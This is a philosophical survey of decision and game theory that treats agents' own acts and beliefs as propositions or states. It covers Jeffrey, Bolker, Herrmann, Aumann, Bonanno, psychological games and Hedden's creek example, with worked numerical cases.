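Savage's table has no entry for the proposition that Ann will hike or for Bob's confidence. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey treats both the same way as the weather. In his theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, meaning things that can be true or false. An agent can have a credence in "I will leap", in "my credence that I'd make it is 0.6" and in "it will rain", and she can welcome or dread each. Jeffrey's reason, quoted by Schwarz (2020) in *Objects of Choice*, is that the agent is "part of nature", so a description of nature includes her acts.

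### Desirability

Jeffrey measures how welcome a proposition would be by its desirability. This is the average value of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how probable each of them is if it is true:

des(A) = Σ P(w given A) × u(w)

Here w runs over the ways the world could be, and u(w) is how much the agent values each.

Suppose it is the evening before the jump, and Bob doesn't know how he will feel at the edge. He expects his credence that he would make it to be either 0.9 or 0.5, and as before, his chance of success will match it. With the earlier payoffs (+10 for getting across, −40 for falling, 0 for staying), leaping has an expected value of 5 in the first case and −15 in the second. He also expects to be more likely to leap if he is confident.

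| | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.9, and he leaps | 0.4 | 5 |
| Credence 0.9, and he stays | 0.1 | 0 |
| Credence 0.5, and he leaps | 0.1 | −15 |
| Credence 0.5, and he stays | 0.4 | 0 |

The desirability of "I will leap" is (0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × (−15)) ÷ 0.5 = 1, and that of "I will stay" is 0. The same calculation gives "my credence will be 0.9" a desirability of (0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 0) ÷ 0.5 = 4 and "my credence will be 0.5" a desirability of −3. So Bob ranks acts and attitudes in a single list, with being confident first, then leaping, staying and being unsure.

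Leaping outranks staying only because it is a sign of confidence. If Bob thought the two credences equally likely whether or not he leapt, leaping would have a desirability of −5. Jeffrey originally advised agents to choose the act with the highest desirability, which is evidential decision theory. The case shows why causal decision theorists object. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, thinks the objection may succeed against Jeffrey's theory as an account of decision but not as an account of value. Bob would be right to be pleased if he learned that he was going to leap, whether or not this is a reason to leap. Causal decision theorists such as Joyce have also built their own rule on Jeffrey's propositions, so someone can reject Jeffrey's advice and still treat attitudes as facts like any others.

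This scheme represents intentions as patterns of credence. Jeffrey's example, in the later chapter *Decision*, is a person who means to die rather than live with dishonour. His intention appears as a credence of only 0.01 in being dishonoured today and alive tomorrow, against 0.33 for each of the other three combinations. With Jeffrey's values, death (desirability 0.5) ranks above dishonour (−2.9), but life (6.8) also ranks above honour (5.5). These rankings are consistent because the news that he is dishonoured and the news that he is alive each change what else he should expect.

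### Bolker's theorem

Jeffrey's formula takes credences and values as given. The mathematician Ethan Bolker started instead from an agent's ranking of propositions and asked when such numbers must exist. Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, supplied the mathematics, and Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, applied it to Jeffrey's theory. If the ranking meets certain conditions, there are two functions P and v such that

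she weakly prefers A to B exactly when v(A) ÷ P(A) ≥ v(B) ÷ P(B)

and the desirability of A is v(A) ÷ P(A). P is a probability measure. The other function, v, is a signed measure, which means that it adds up over propositions that exclude each other, as probability does, but can be negative. In Bob's table, v("I will leap") is 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × (−15) = 0.5. Dividing by the probability of leaping, which is also 0.5, gives the desirability of 1.

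The central condition is averaging. If A and B can't both be true and an agent prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she must be indifferent between each of them and "A or B". Both requirements follow from the formula des(A or B) = w × des(A) + (1 − w) × des(B), where des is desirability and w is the probability of A given that one of the two is true. Suppose Ann values hiking at 10 and gardening at 8, and is 90% confident that she will hike if she does either. "I will hike or garden" then has a desirability of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. The probability she assigns to her own act, which Savage's theory doesn't use, therefore affects how she ranks this proposition.

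Another condition, impartiality, concerns equal probabilities. Suppose Ann likes two mutually exclusive propositions equally, and we join each by "or" to a third that she likes more. She should be indifferent between the two combined propositions only if the first two are equally probable. Impartiality requires that she be indifferent for every such third proposition or for none.

Averaging also excludes propositions with a probability of zero. Broome explains that if B had zero probability, "A or B" would be exactly as desirable as A, and so would not lie strictly between A and B. The exclusion holds even though a dart can land at an exact point that had zero probability, because Bolker's theorem assumes that every proposition divides into more specific ones, so none is as specific as a point. For the same reason, the theory has no final outcomes. Savage had listed a refreshing swim with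 friends as a consequence, but Broome points out that the swimmer might get cramp and drown, so even the value of the swim depends on credences.

The theorem is weaker than Savage's in one respect, because the same ranking can fit several sets of credences. Suppose Ann's ranking fits probabilities of 0.5 each for rain and dry weather, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. The conversion that Broome sets out gives another fit, with probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for dry weather, and desirabilities of 0.83 and −1.25. Both fits produce the same ranking, provided that nothing she ranks has a desirability of −5 or lower on the first scale. We need further information to settle which credences are hers, such as which of two propositions she is more confident of. So her ranking of "I will hike or garden" alone does not reveal her act probability.

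### Richness and austerity

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defends Jeffrey's theory as the better model of an agent who regards herself as part of the world. It uses two tests from Herrmann's *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023). A model is rich if it contains every proposition the agent can entertain, including those about herself, and austere if it leaves out whatever she is certain is impossible. The standard is the agent's own view of the world, not physics, so the model of someone who believes in angels may include angels.

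Savage's theory fails the test of richness because it gives Ann no credence that she will hike. Herrmann adds that it leaves out how she comes to think hiking is available, although learning this could change many of her other beliefs. The theory also fails the test of austerity because the agent must rank every function from states to consequences, including the many that match no act anyone could perform.

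Jeffrey's example is a gamble that brings thermonuclear war next week if a coin lands heads and fine weather if it lands tails. No one can connect a coin to war and weather in this way. To take the offer seriously, the agent would have to entertain "alarming and bizarre hypotheses" about the person making it. Doing so would change the very credences about war and weather that the gamble was supposed to measure.

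Jeffrey's agent instead compares propositions joined by "or", and these propositions keep the probabilities she already gives them. Herrmann shows how much this matters. Suppose Ann's credences are 0.001 in war next week, 0.5 in fine weather and one in a million in receiving a billion dollars by post. Let their desirabilities be −100, 1 and 50, and suppose that no two of them can happen together. In Savage's theory, replacing fine weather with the billion dollars improves the gamble on the coin. In Jeffrey's theory, "war or fine weather" has a desirability of about 0.8, whereas "war or a billion dollars" is close to −100, because if either happens, it is almost certainly the war. Ann should therefore prefer "war or fine weather", even though she would much rather have the money than the weather.

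One commenter on the post objects that Savage's terms are flexible, and that a modeller can include facts about the agent in the states. This would work for Bob's confidence but not for what Ann is now choosing, since a state that settled her choice could not be used to compare her acts. Each distinction added to the states also multiplies the impossible acts she has to rank, so enriching the theory this way makes it less austere.

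The same commenter's stronger point in Savage's favour is that his method needs only a preference order over acts, whereas Jeffrey and Bolker need a ranking of a much more structured and theoretical set of objects. An experimenter can offer Ann a choice between hiking and gardening, but not a choice between rain and dry weather. The argument from richness and austerity is persuasive if the aim is to describe the world as Ann sees it, but it should be less persuasive to an economist who wants to infer her beliefs from her choices.

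### Which facts are up to the agent

Jeffrey gained this generality by removing the distinction between acts and everything else, but anyone who wants to advise Ann needs that distinction. She prefers "I hike" to "I garden" and "it stays dry" to "it rains", and nothing in her credences or desirabilities so far shows that only the first pair is a choice.

Jeffrey's answer was that an act is a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". Herrmann objects that this leaves the modeller to supply the list of acts from outside. Ann has her own opinions about what she can do, and a rich model should include them. Jeffrey's answer also lets in too much, as Schwarz, in *Overlapping acts*, points out. Suppose the mushroom from the earlier example is in fact a paddy straw. By eating it, the hunter makes it true that "if it is a paddy straw I am satisfied, and if it is a death cap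 I live for ever", since in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. But nobody would include this among her options. (Which descriptions of an act should count as options is a further question.)

In *Decision*, Jeffrey tries to identify acts by how credences change. While an agent deliberates, she takes changes in her other credences to follow from changes in her credences about what she will do. The student with the exam is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. As her credence that she will study rises from 0.5 to 0.8, these conditional credences stay the same, and her overall credence in passing rises from 0.55 to 0.76. But her credence that she will study, given that she passes, rises from 0.82 to 0.95. Jeffrey suggests that this asymmetry shows that she treats studying as the cause and passing as the effect. However,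 rain and wet streets have the same asymmetry, so it can distinguish causes from effects but not acts from other causes.

Herrmann proposes looking at how an agent expects to respond to news. The agent takes herself to control a set of alternatives if news that makes one of them more desirable also makes it more probable. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance of rain on Saturday. Hiking is now worth 10 if it is dry and 3 if it rains, and gardening is worth 8 either way. Whatever the weather, she has an even chance of hearing an accurate forecast before she decides. Without a forecast, hiking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6 on average, so she will hike unless she hears that it will rain.

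| | Probability | What Ann does | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, and she hears the forecast | 0.1 | Gardens | 8 |
| Rain, and she doesn't hear it | 0.1 | Hikes | 3 |
| Dry, whether or not she hears the forecast | 0.8 | Hikes | 10 |

Complete control requires that, for each alternative, some possible news would make it the most desirable and also make Ann certain to take it. It also requires that no possible news would make an alternative the most desirable without making her certain to take it. For gardening, the news is that it will rain. Given rain, gardening is worth 8 and hiking 3, and her credence that she will garden goes from 0.1 to 1 when she hears the forecast. For hiking, hearing nothing is enough. "I hike" has a desirability of (0.1 × 3 + 0.8 × 10) ÷ 0.9 = 9.2, which is higher than gardening's 8, and if she hears nothing she is certain to hike. Hearing that it will be dry doesn't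 violate the second condition, since she never gardens on a dry day and gardening then has no desirability to compare.

The weather fails the same test. If Ann hears that friends want to join her, a dry Saturday becomes more desirable but no more probable.

Herrmann has a weaker condition for partial control. Hearing the news only has to make the better alternative more probable than it would be if the news were true but Ann might not have heard it. For example, gardening has a probability of 0.5 given rain alone, and hearing about the rain raises this to 1. The woman who keeps 30% of her exercise resolutions would have partial control over whether she runs the marathon, because deciding to train makes running it more likely but not certain.

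On this account, Ann either hikes or gardens in each possible world, and her control consists in how her uncertainty is spread across the worlds, so no single world contains it. She therefore loses control when she has nothing left to learn. Once she is certain that she will hike, "I garden" drops out of the model. Herrmann accepts this and gives up the idea of a moment at which she could genuinely do either. List's teetotaller, who is certain not to order a whisky but could, would have to say that whisky is not an option for him. Herrmann would also not count the choice between hiking and gardening as under Ann's control if the two were equally good whatever she learned, because deliberating would make no difference to it.

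### Where tracking and control come apart

Herrmann leaves open whether tracking is sufficient for control, and there is reason to doubt that it is. Suppose Ann's partner decides what they both do on Saturday, wants exactly what she wants, and hears the forecast whenever she does. The probability that they hike still tracks the desirability of hiking, even though Ann doesn't decide whether they hike.

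The condition, as Herrmann states it, also misses some cases of control. If the chance of rain rises to 40%, hiking without a forecast is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2, so Ann will garden unless she hears that it will be dry. She has as much control as before. But she now hikes only on days she knows to be dry, so "I hike" has a desirability of 10 and "I garden" has 8. If she hears nothing, she is certain to garden even though "I hike" is more desirable, which violates the condition. The desirability of 10 reflects what hiking would indicate about the weather, just as Bob's leap indicated his confidence.

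Both problems are reasons to count only what Ann's learning or hiking would cause. Her hearing the forecast doesn't cause her partner's decision, and hiking after hearing nothing would be worth 7.2, not 10. Herrmann considers replacing the ordinary conditional probabilities with causal ones, and leaves for later work whether desirability should also have a causal version. But Jeffrey thought the main virtue of his theory was that it made no use of causal notions, and a causal test would reintroduce them to answer the question his theory left open.

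The test also applies to attitudes. Suppose Ann may look out of the window before she leaves the house. If it is raining, believing so is useful because she will take an umbrella, and seeing the rain makes her certain to believe it. If it is dry, not believing in rain is useful, and seeing the dry street makes her certain not to believe in it. Her belief can therefore track its desirability even though she is only following the evidence and not choosing what to believe. The difference would show if Ann heard that someone would pay her to believe in rain on a dry day, because the belief would become more desirable but probably no more likely. But if she is certain that nobody will ever make such an offer, austerity keeps it out of her model, and her belief about the weather can then count as something she controls under Herrmann's condition.

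## States in game theory that record what players choose and believe

Suppose Ann and Bob want to spend Saturday together but can't reach each other to agree on a plan. Each has to go to either the hills or the garden. They get 3 each if they meet in the hills, 1 each if they meet in the garden, and nothing if they miss each other. Ann should go to the hills if her credence that Bob will go there is above 1/4. Bob is in the same position, so his choice depends on what he expects Ann to do. To predict his choice, Ann therefore needs a belief about what he expects her to do, and Bob needs the same kind of belief about her.

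The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes an approach that treats other people's acts like natural disasters, as uncertain facts about the world to which an agent assigns credences. Bob's choice can therefore be a state in Ann's decision table, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. His beliefs belong there too, because they help her predict his choice and she cannot change them when she chooses. For Bob, the same is true of Ann's choice and beliefs. A theorist who wants a single set of states for both players therefore has to include both players' attitudes, so each player's own attitudes are part of the states she considers.

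### Types and beliefs about beliefs

Ann's first-order beliefs are her credences about what Bob will do. Her second-order beliefs are her credences about combinations of what he will do and what he believes she will do, and the levels continue without end. Game theorists call this sequence a hierarchy of beliefs.

Writing out an infinite sequence for each player is impractical. John Harsanyi solved this in a series of papers in 1967–68 by giving each player a set of possible types. Each type comes with a probability for every combination of the other players' choices and types. In the example below, adapted from the encyclopedia to Ann and Bob's Saturday, Ann has one type and Bob has two. The numbers are Ann's credences.

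| | Bob goes to the hills | Bob goes to the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is certain that Ann will go to the hills | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bob is 0.2 confident that she will | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The first column adds up to 0.9, so Ann is 0.9 confident that Bob will go to the hills. Going there is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to her, and going to the garden is worth 0.1. The rows have equal sums, so she thinks it equally likely that Bob is certain she will go to the hills and that he mostly expects her in the garden. Higher-level beliefs follow from the same table. For example, Ann has only one type, so Bob knows that she is 0.9 confident of finding him in the hills.

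The table combines choices with beliefs because Ann may also want to know whether Bob is rational. If he is only 0.2 confident that she will go to the hills, going there is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to him and going to the garden is worth 0.8, so he should go to the garden. Ann's credence that he has this belief and goes to the hills anyway is 0.4, so her credence that he chooses rationally is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The row and column totals alone don't determine this figure, since they are compatible with anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

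Beliefs about rationality can rule out an act that would otherwise be reasonable. In another of the encyclopedia's games, one of Ann's options gives her 4 if Bob makes a particular choice and nothing if he doesn't. But a different choice gives Bob more whatever Ann does, so if she believes he is rational, she should not expect to get the 4. When all the players are rational, believe that the others are rational, believe that the others believe this, and so on, they choose only acts that survive repeated elimination of this kind.

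A list of types in Harsanyi's method might leave out some possible hierarchy. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed that some type space contains every coherent hierarchy of probabilities. Coherence means that the levels agree, so Ann can't be 0.9 confident at the first level that Bob will go to the hills and 0.7 confident of it at the second.

Players in these hierarchies have no uncertainty about themselves. The 0.2 in the table is Bob's credence about Ann's act. The standard assumption is that Ann is certain of her own choice and beliefs.

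### Aumann's model

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, makes every player's choice part of the state. The model has a finite set of states, each of which specifies everything any player might be uncertain about. A prior gives each state a probability before anyone learns anything. Each player has an information partition, which sorts the states into groups. She knows which group contains the true state, but not which state in the group it is. A function specifies the action each player takes at each state. Her action must be the same at every state in a group, so she always knows which action she is taking.

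One of the paper's examples is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve (the cautious choice) or drive on (the bold choice). Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob is cautious | Bob is bold |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is cautious | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann is bold | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose there are three states with a prior of 1/3 each, and none in which both drivers are bold.

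| State | Ann | Bob | States Ann can't rule out | States Bob can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cautious | cautious | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | cautious | bold | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 3 | bold | cautious | 3 | 1 and 3 |

At state 1 or 2, Ann knows that she is cautious and thinks Bob is equally likely to be cautious or bold. Caution is worth (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4 to her, and boldness would be worth (7 + 0) ÷ 2 = 3.5. At state 3, she knows that Bob is cautious, so boldness is worth 7 and caution would be worth 6. She therefore maximises her expected payoff at every state, and by symmetry Bob does too. Before learning anything, each expects a payoff of (6 + 2 + 7) ÷ 3 = 5.

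Players can't reach this result in a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies and any randomising is independent. Chicken has three Nash equilibria, with payoffs of (2, 7), (7, 2) and (4⅔, 4⅔). Drawing lots between them couldn't give both players 5 either, because the two players' payoffs add up to at most 9⅓ in each equilibrium.

The one-third distribution is a correlated equilibrium. A mediator could produce it by picking one of the three cells at random and privately telling each driver only her own part. The drivers are in equilibrium if neither can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. Aumann's theorem doesn't require a mediator. If every player maximises at every state and they all share one prior, the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium.

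The proof takes a few lines. Within each of her groups of states, a player's action does at least as well on average as any fixed alternative:

E[u(her action, the others' actions) given the group] ≥ E[u(alternative, the others' actions) given the group]

Any plan for disobeying a mediator assigns one alternative to each recommendation, and so to each group. Multiplying each inequality by its group's probability and adding the results shows that no such plan has a higher expected payoff than obeying, which is the definition of a correlated equilibrium. The converse also holds, because the mediator's possible draws can serve as the states.

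The players also need to share a prior. Aumann defends this by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, whereas tastes may differ without any such basis. If priors may differ, the theorem allows very odd results, such as the paper's example of a zero-sum game in which each player expects to win 3. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, replies that the defence is purely formal and that it is hard to say what a common prior would mean in practice. This is even harder to say for a player's own acts. In the chicken model, Ann's prior assigns a probability of 1/3 to her being bold, although she may never have regarded her own driving this way.

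### An outside observer's description

Hédoin notes that Aumann's states, unlike Savage's, include the decision-maker's own choice. Aumann argues that Ann is still free to choose her action, even though she is cautious at state 1 and it may seem that nothing she decides could change that. In his account, the states describe the game as an outside observer would see it, and they include Ann's action because the observer doesn't know what she wants to do.

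Ann has a reason to adopt this perspective herself. At state 1 she knows she is cautious, but Bob doesn't. To predict what he will do, she has to consider what he thinks she might do, including things she knows she isn't doing. Her model has to include state 3 because Bob can't rule it out.

The same reading changes what it means for a player to choose at random. On the traditional view, someone playing matching pennies should toss her coin so that her opponent can't predict her. In Aumann's model, she picks heads or tails and knows which she has picked. The probability of 1/2 is her opponent's credence about her choice. The only probability a player assigns to her own actions at this stage of the game is certainty about the one she has settled on.

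A second objection is that Ann seems to treat her own choice as a clue to Bob's, since her information includes her own action and she uses that information to predict him. Aumann calls this paradox illusory because a player conditions on the substantive information that leads her to choose as she does, and the choice itself adds no further information.

If a mediator has told Ann to be cautious, then given this information Bob is equally likely to be cautious or bold, whatever she now does. Boldness is therefore worth 3.5 to her and caution 4. If she conditioned on her own act instead, boldness would appear to be worth 7, because Bob is cautious in every state in which she is bold, while caution would still be worth 4. She would then always be bold, and if Bob reasoned the same way, they would crash and get nothing.

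This defence works well when there is a mediator, because hearing a recommendation and following it are different events. But Aumann intends the theorem to apply without a mediator, and in the three-state model Ann has the information "state 1 or state 2" exactly when she is cautious. To separate her information from her action, we have to imagine her acting boldly with that information, which she does in none of the three states.

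### What a deviation means

In *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, Gilboa (1993) finds a possible inconsistency in standard ways of formalising knowledge and decision. The paper starts from the argument that two identical, rational players should cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma because they are bound to choose alike. Gilboa concludes that, whether or not this argument succeeds, a formal account of choice must avoid assuming that an agent knows her own choice.

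Aumann's model does assume this at every state. The assumption also conflicts with the weaker thesis that Rabinowicz distinguished, that someone choosing among options gives none of them a probability of 0 or 1. One answer is that Ann has already chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most of this literature concerns the stage at which the players have made their decisions but don't yet know each other's. At that stage, there is no problem with Ann knowing her own choice. But the model then checks a decision she has already made and doesn't explain how she made it.

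Even a check of this kind requires comparing what Ann did with what she didn't do. Stalnaker (1996) observes in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* that deliberating involves reasoning about situations the agent knows will never come about. At state 1, Ann's being bold is such a situation. Bonanno argues in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that a list of states, choices and beliefs isn't enough to evaluate it. We also need to specify which state would have obtained if she had been bold.

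There are two natural answers, and each changes something besides her act. The first is that her beliefs about Bob would have been the same. She would then have been irrational to be bold, because she thought him equally likely to be cautious or bold, which makes boldness worth 3.5 and caution worth 4. The second is that she would still have been rational. She must then have been at least 2/3 confident that Bob was cautious, because otherwise boldness is worth less than caution. State 3 fits the second answer, and her boldness is worth 7 there.

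Aumann's definition of rationality gives the first answer, because it compares all of Ann's actions using the beliefs she actually has. Bonanno points out that this assumes a form of independence, in which supposing that she acts differently gives Ann no reason to change her beliefs about what others do. Hyun Song Shin made this assumption an explicit axiom in 1992. In 2006 Oliver Board defined rationality by what a player believes would happen if she acted differently, and proved that this agrees with Aumann's definition exactly when she believes this independence holds.

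The usual defence of independence is causal. Stalnaker holds that when players choose independently, as they do in this kind of game, one player's choice can't influence what the others believe or do. Without the independence assumption, a player can rationally cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Bonanno's version, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. A player who believes that her partner will do whatever she does expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

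Bonanno thinks this belief may be far-fetched but isn't necessarily irrational, and notes that game theorists already accept similar beliefs about third parties. In Aumann's example, two players went to the same business school. A third player who doesn't know what the school teaches may expect the two to act alike, even though neither influences the other. Bonanno asks why, if a common cause can justify this expectation about two other people, it can't justify a similar one about oneself and another person.

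The argument shows that Ann can coherently believe that her act and Bob's are correlated, but not that she should use the correlation in choosing. The third player predicts both acts and controls neither, whereas Ann controls her own. If the common cause has already had its effect, she can't change Bob's act by changing hers. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about what she should do then, and including her act in the state doesn't settle which theory is right.

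### Leaving the choice open within the state

Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, keeps acts in the states but changes what the agent believes about them. At every state, she thinks she might take any of her available acts, and she assigns them no probabilities. This models her beliefs before she has decided.

In the paper's example, Bob is about to shower in a foreign hotel. The left-hand tap is unmarked and the right-hand one is marked "c", which he takes to mean "cold". But he is in Italy, where it stands for *caldo* ("hot"). Each state specifies how the pipes run, which tap he turns and what water he gets. Bob considers two states possible, one in which he turns the left tap and gets hot water and one in which he turns the right tap and gets cold.

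His beliefs are the same whichever tap he turns. Turning the left tap is rational, although he will get cold water, and turning the right tap is irrational, although he will get hot. He can compare the taps by looking only at the states he considers possible, so he doesn't need to ask what would have happened if he had done something he knows he isn't doing.

This model is consistent with Gilboa's warning, but independence is still a separate assumption. Bonanno requires the agent to hold the same beliefs about her circumstances whichever act she supposes she will take. This rules out believing that the act affects the circumstances or that the circumstances determine the act.

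The model also has a drawback, which Bonanno accepts. Bob can't know that his choice will be rational, because he doesn't know which tap he will turn. This makes the model incompatible in most games with Aumann's theorem, which requires every player to maximise at every state. In Bonanno's model, each available act occurs at some state that the agent considers possible, and her beliefs are the same at all of these states, so she fails to maximise at some of these states unless all her acts are equally good. Other people can still be certain that she will choose rationally. In another of the paper's examples, an onlooker at a card game is sure that a player won't bet on a card he knows to be the lower one, while the player himself hasn't decided yet.

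### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

In all of these games, Bob's beliefs matter to Ann only because they help her predict what he will do. In a psychological game, beliefs affect the payoffs directly. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced such games in 1989, arguing that traditional game theory was poorly equipped to model people who care about emotions, intentions or the opinions of others (Battigalli and Dufwenberg 2009, *Dynamic psychological games*).

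Guilt provides a simple example. Suppose Bob has 10 and can keep it all or give Ann half. If her credence that he will share is q, she expects to receive 5q on average, so she gets 5q less than she expected if he keeps the money. Suppose guilt lowers Bob's payoff by 2 for each unit of this shortfall. Sharing is then worth 5 to him, and keeping is worth 10 − 2 × 5q, or 10 − 10q.

| Ann's credence that Bob will share | Value to Bob of keeping | Value to Bob of sharing | What Bob should do |
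|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 5 | Keep |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 0.8 | 2 | 5 | Share |

An ordinary game assigns one payoff to each combination of acts. Here "Bob keeps the money" has no single payoff, because its value depends on what Ann believed beforehand. Bob can't observe q, so he has to rely on a second-order belief, his estimate of q. If he knows Ann is certain that he will share, he shares, and if he knows she is certain that he won't, he keeps the money. Her belief is correct in both cases, although the sums of money are the same.

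For Bob, q is an ordinary fact about someone else, and he could treat each value of it as a separate state. The case is different when a player's own beliefs affect her payoff. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2022) surveys models that allow for this and for concern about other people's beliefs. Suppose Ann also suffers in proportion to the shortfall. If Bob is going to keep the money, she will be better off the less she expected. Her credence then helps determine how well she does, but it isn't one of the acts she chooses between.

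Experimenters have tested for guilt by asking people in Bob's position what they think the other player expects. Those who think the other player expects more tend to share more, as the guilt model predicts. In 2010 Tore Ellingsen and colleagues pointed out that a player's intention to share could instead affect his belief about what the other player expects. People often take their own inclinations as evidence of what others are like, so someone who already means to share may conclude that the other person expects it. In that case, the correlation would not be evidence that Bob feels guilt.

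### Beliefs that no model can include together

Aumann holds that the players can't be uncertain about each other's information partitions. If Bob didn't know which states Ann could tell apart, the descriptions of the states would be incomplete, and some state would have to be split into several. But each split creates new possibilities for the players to have beliefs about, and it isn't obvious that the splitting can be completed.

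A model can include every belief that players might hold about each other if those beliefs are probabilities, as Mertens and Zamir showed. It can't if a belief is the set of possibilities that a player hasn't ruled out and every such set counts as a possible belief. Suppose Ann has two types. They form four sets, counting the empty set, so Bob needs four types, one for each set. Ann then needs 16 types, one for each set of Bob's types. Each player would need more types than the other, which is impossible.

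A modeller might reply that most of these sets are of no interest, and that it would be enough to include the beliefs that the players could put into words. Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler showed in 2006 that this is still too much to ask. Their argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, uses the notion of an assumption, which is a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. Consider the following description:

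Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

Suppose Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. She is aware of her own beliefs, so she knows that she believes this. According to the description, she also thinks that Bob assumes she believes it. She must then think that his assumption is right, which contradicts the supposition. Suppose instead that she doesn't believe his assumption is wrong. She is aware of that too, and she still thinks Bob assumes that she does believe it. She must then think that his assumption is wrong, which is again a contradiction.

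Brandenburger and Keisler turned this paradox into a theorem. In any model where beliefs are sets of the other player's types, there is at least one assumption that no type holds, even though it can be defined in the model's own vocabulary using first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some". Thomas Mariotti, Martin Meier and Michele Piccione avoided this result in 2005 by letting players assume only sets with suitable mathematical properties. Their model includes every assumption of the permitted kind, but the modeller has to decide in advance which kinds of belief to permit.

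## The view that options are decisions

In the game of chicken, a driver can swerve or drive on because the game theorist stipulates that she can. Outside a game, nobody supplies a list of options, and an agent may be able to do something without knowing it, or believe she can do something when she can't. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) concludes that her only options are the decisions she can make, so the rows of the table should list decisions rather than bodily acts. Since a decision is a kind of attitude, on this view she only ever chooses attitudes of that kind.

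### Jane at the creek

Hedden asks what an agent ought to do given her beliefs. In this sense, the mushroom hunter ought to go hungry even if the mushroom is safe. This "ought" is supposed to guide the agent, determine whether she deserves criticism, and predict what she will do if she is rational. A ranking like Jeffrey's can't do this alone, because it also includes propositions that nobody can now bring about, such as "someone found a cure for cancer two weeks ago".

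In Hedden's main example, Jane is hiking and comes to a fast, thigh-deep creek. She can ford it, look for an easier crossing upstream or turn back. Fording would be best and she is able to do it, but she seriously doubts that she can. If her options are whatever she is able to do, she ought to ford the creek. Hedden thinks this is wrong, since it would be bizarre to call her irrational for not trying.

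The mistake arises because the expected utility of an act leaves out the chance of failing to perform it. "Jane fords the creek" is true only if she gets across. Suppose getting across is worth 10 to her, being swept away −50, the detour upstream 6 and turning back 0, and that she is 60% confident she would get across if she tried. Fording the creek then has an expected utility of 10, because the probability that she is swept away, given that she fords it, is zero. Deciding to ford it has an expected utility of only 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−50) = −14, so she should take the detour upstream.

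Hedden places three constraints on options. An agent must be able to take each of her options, and she must believe that she can. Options must also supervene on beliefs and desires, meaning that any two agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. To motivate this last constraint, Hedden imagines a Twin Jane who shares all of Jane's beliefs and desires but can't ford her own creek. If options were abilities, Jane ought to cross and Twin Jane ought to go home, although neither could tell which applied to her.

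| What might count as an option | She is able to do it | She believes she is able to | Same for anyone with the same beliefs and desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever she can do | Yes | Not always | No |
| Whatever she believes she can do | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Whatever she knows she can do | Yes | Yes | No |
| The decisions she can make | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Hedden |

Hedden defines an agent's options at a time as a complete list of mutually exclusive propositions of the form "she decides now to do X", each of which she can make true. The view therefore needs an account of which decisions a person can make. Hedden mentions Michael Bratman's, on which she can decide to do something unless she believes that the decision would be ineffective. Others might add that a deep enough aversion can stop someone from deciding to commit murder. Hedden needs only that a person's beliefs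 and desires fix which decisions she can make, and they do on either account.

### Costs of deciding

The view also handles cases in which the decision itself has consequences. Suppose a man would like to skip church tomorrow, and believes that God punishes people who decide to stay away but not those who oversleep. Let staying home be worth 5, going to church 0 and the punishment −20. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that his staying home would result from a decision, staying home has an expected utility of 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3, which is higher than that of going. Deciding to stay home is worth 5 − 20 = −15. Hedden argues that −15 is the relevant figure, because an act that looks good only if the agent doesn't decide on it is not one that she ought to perform.

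In another case, an editor invites a professor to write an article. It would be best to accept and write it, and worst to accept and not write it. The professor can do either, but expects to procrastinate. It seems that she ought to decline, and also that she ought to accept and write the article, but she can't do both. For Hedden, the only question is what the professor should decide now. Since she believes that deciding to accept would lead to the worst outcome, she ought to decide to decline. She may still deserve criticism for being weak-willed, or for believing without good evidence that she is.

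### The duplicate under the bus

Decisions can fail too. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt imagined a demon that watches someone's brain and will intervene if she is about to decide a certain way. The demon's existence doesn't depend on her beliefs or desires, but it seems to affect which decisions she can make. Hedden answered in 2012 that someone in this position can't exercise her rational capacities, so the rational "ought" doesn't apply to her.

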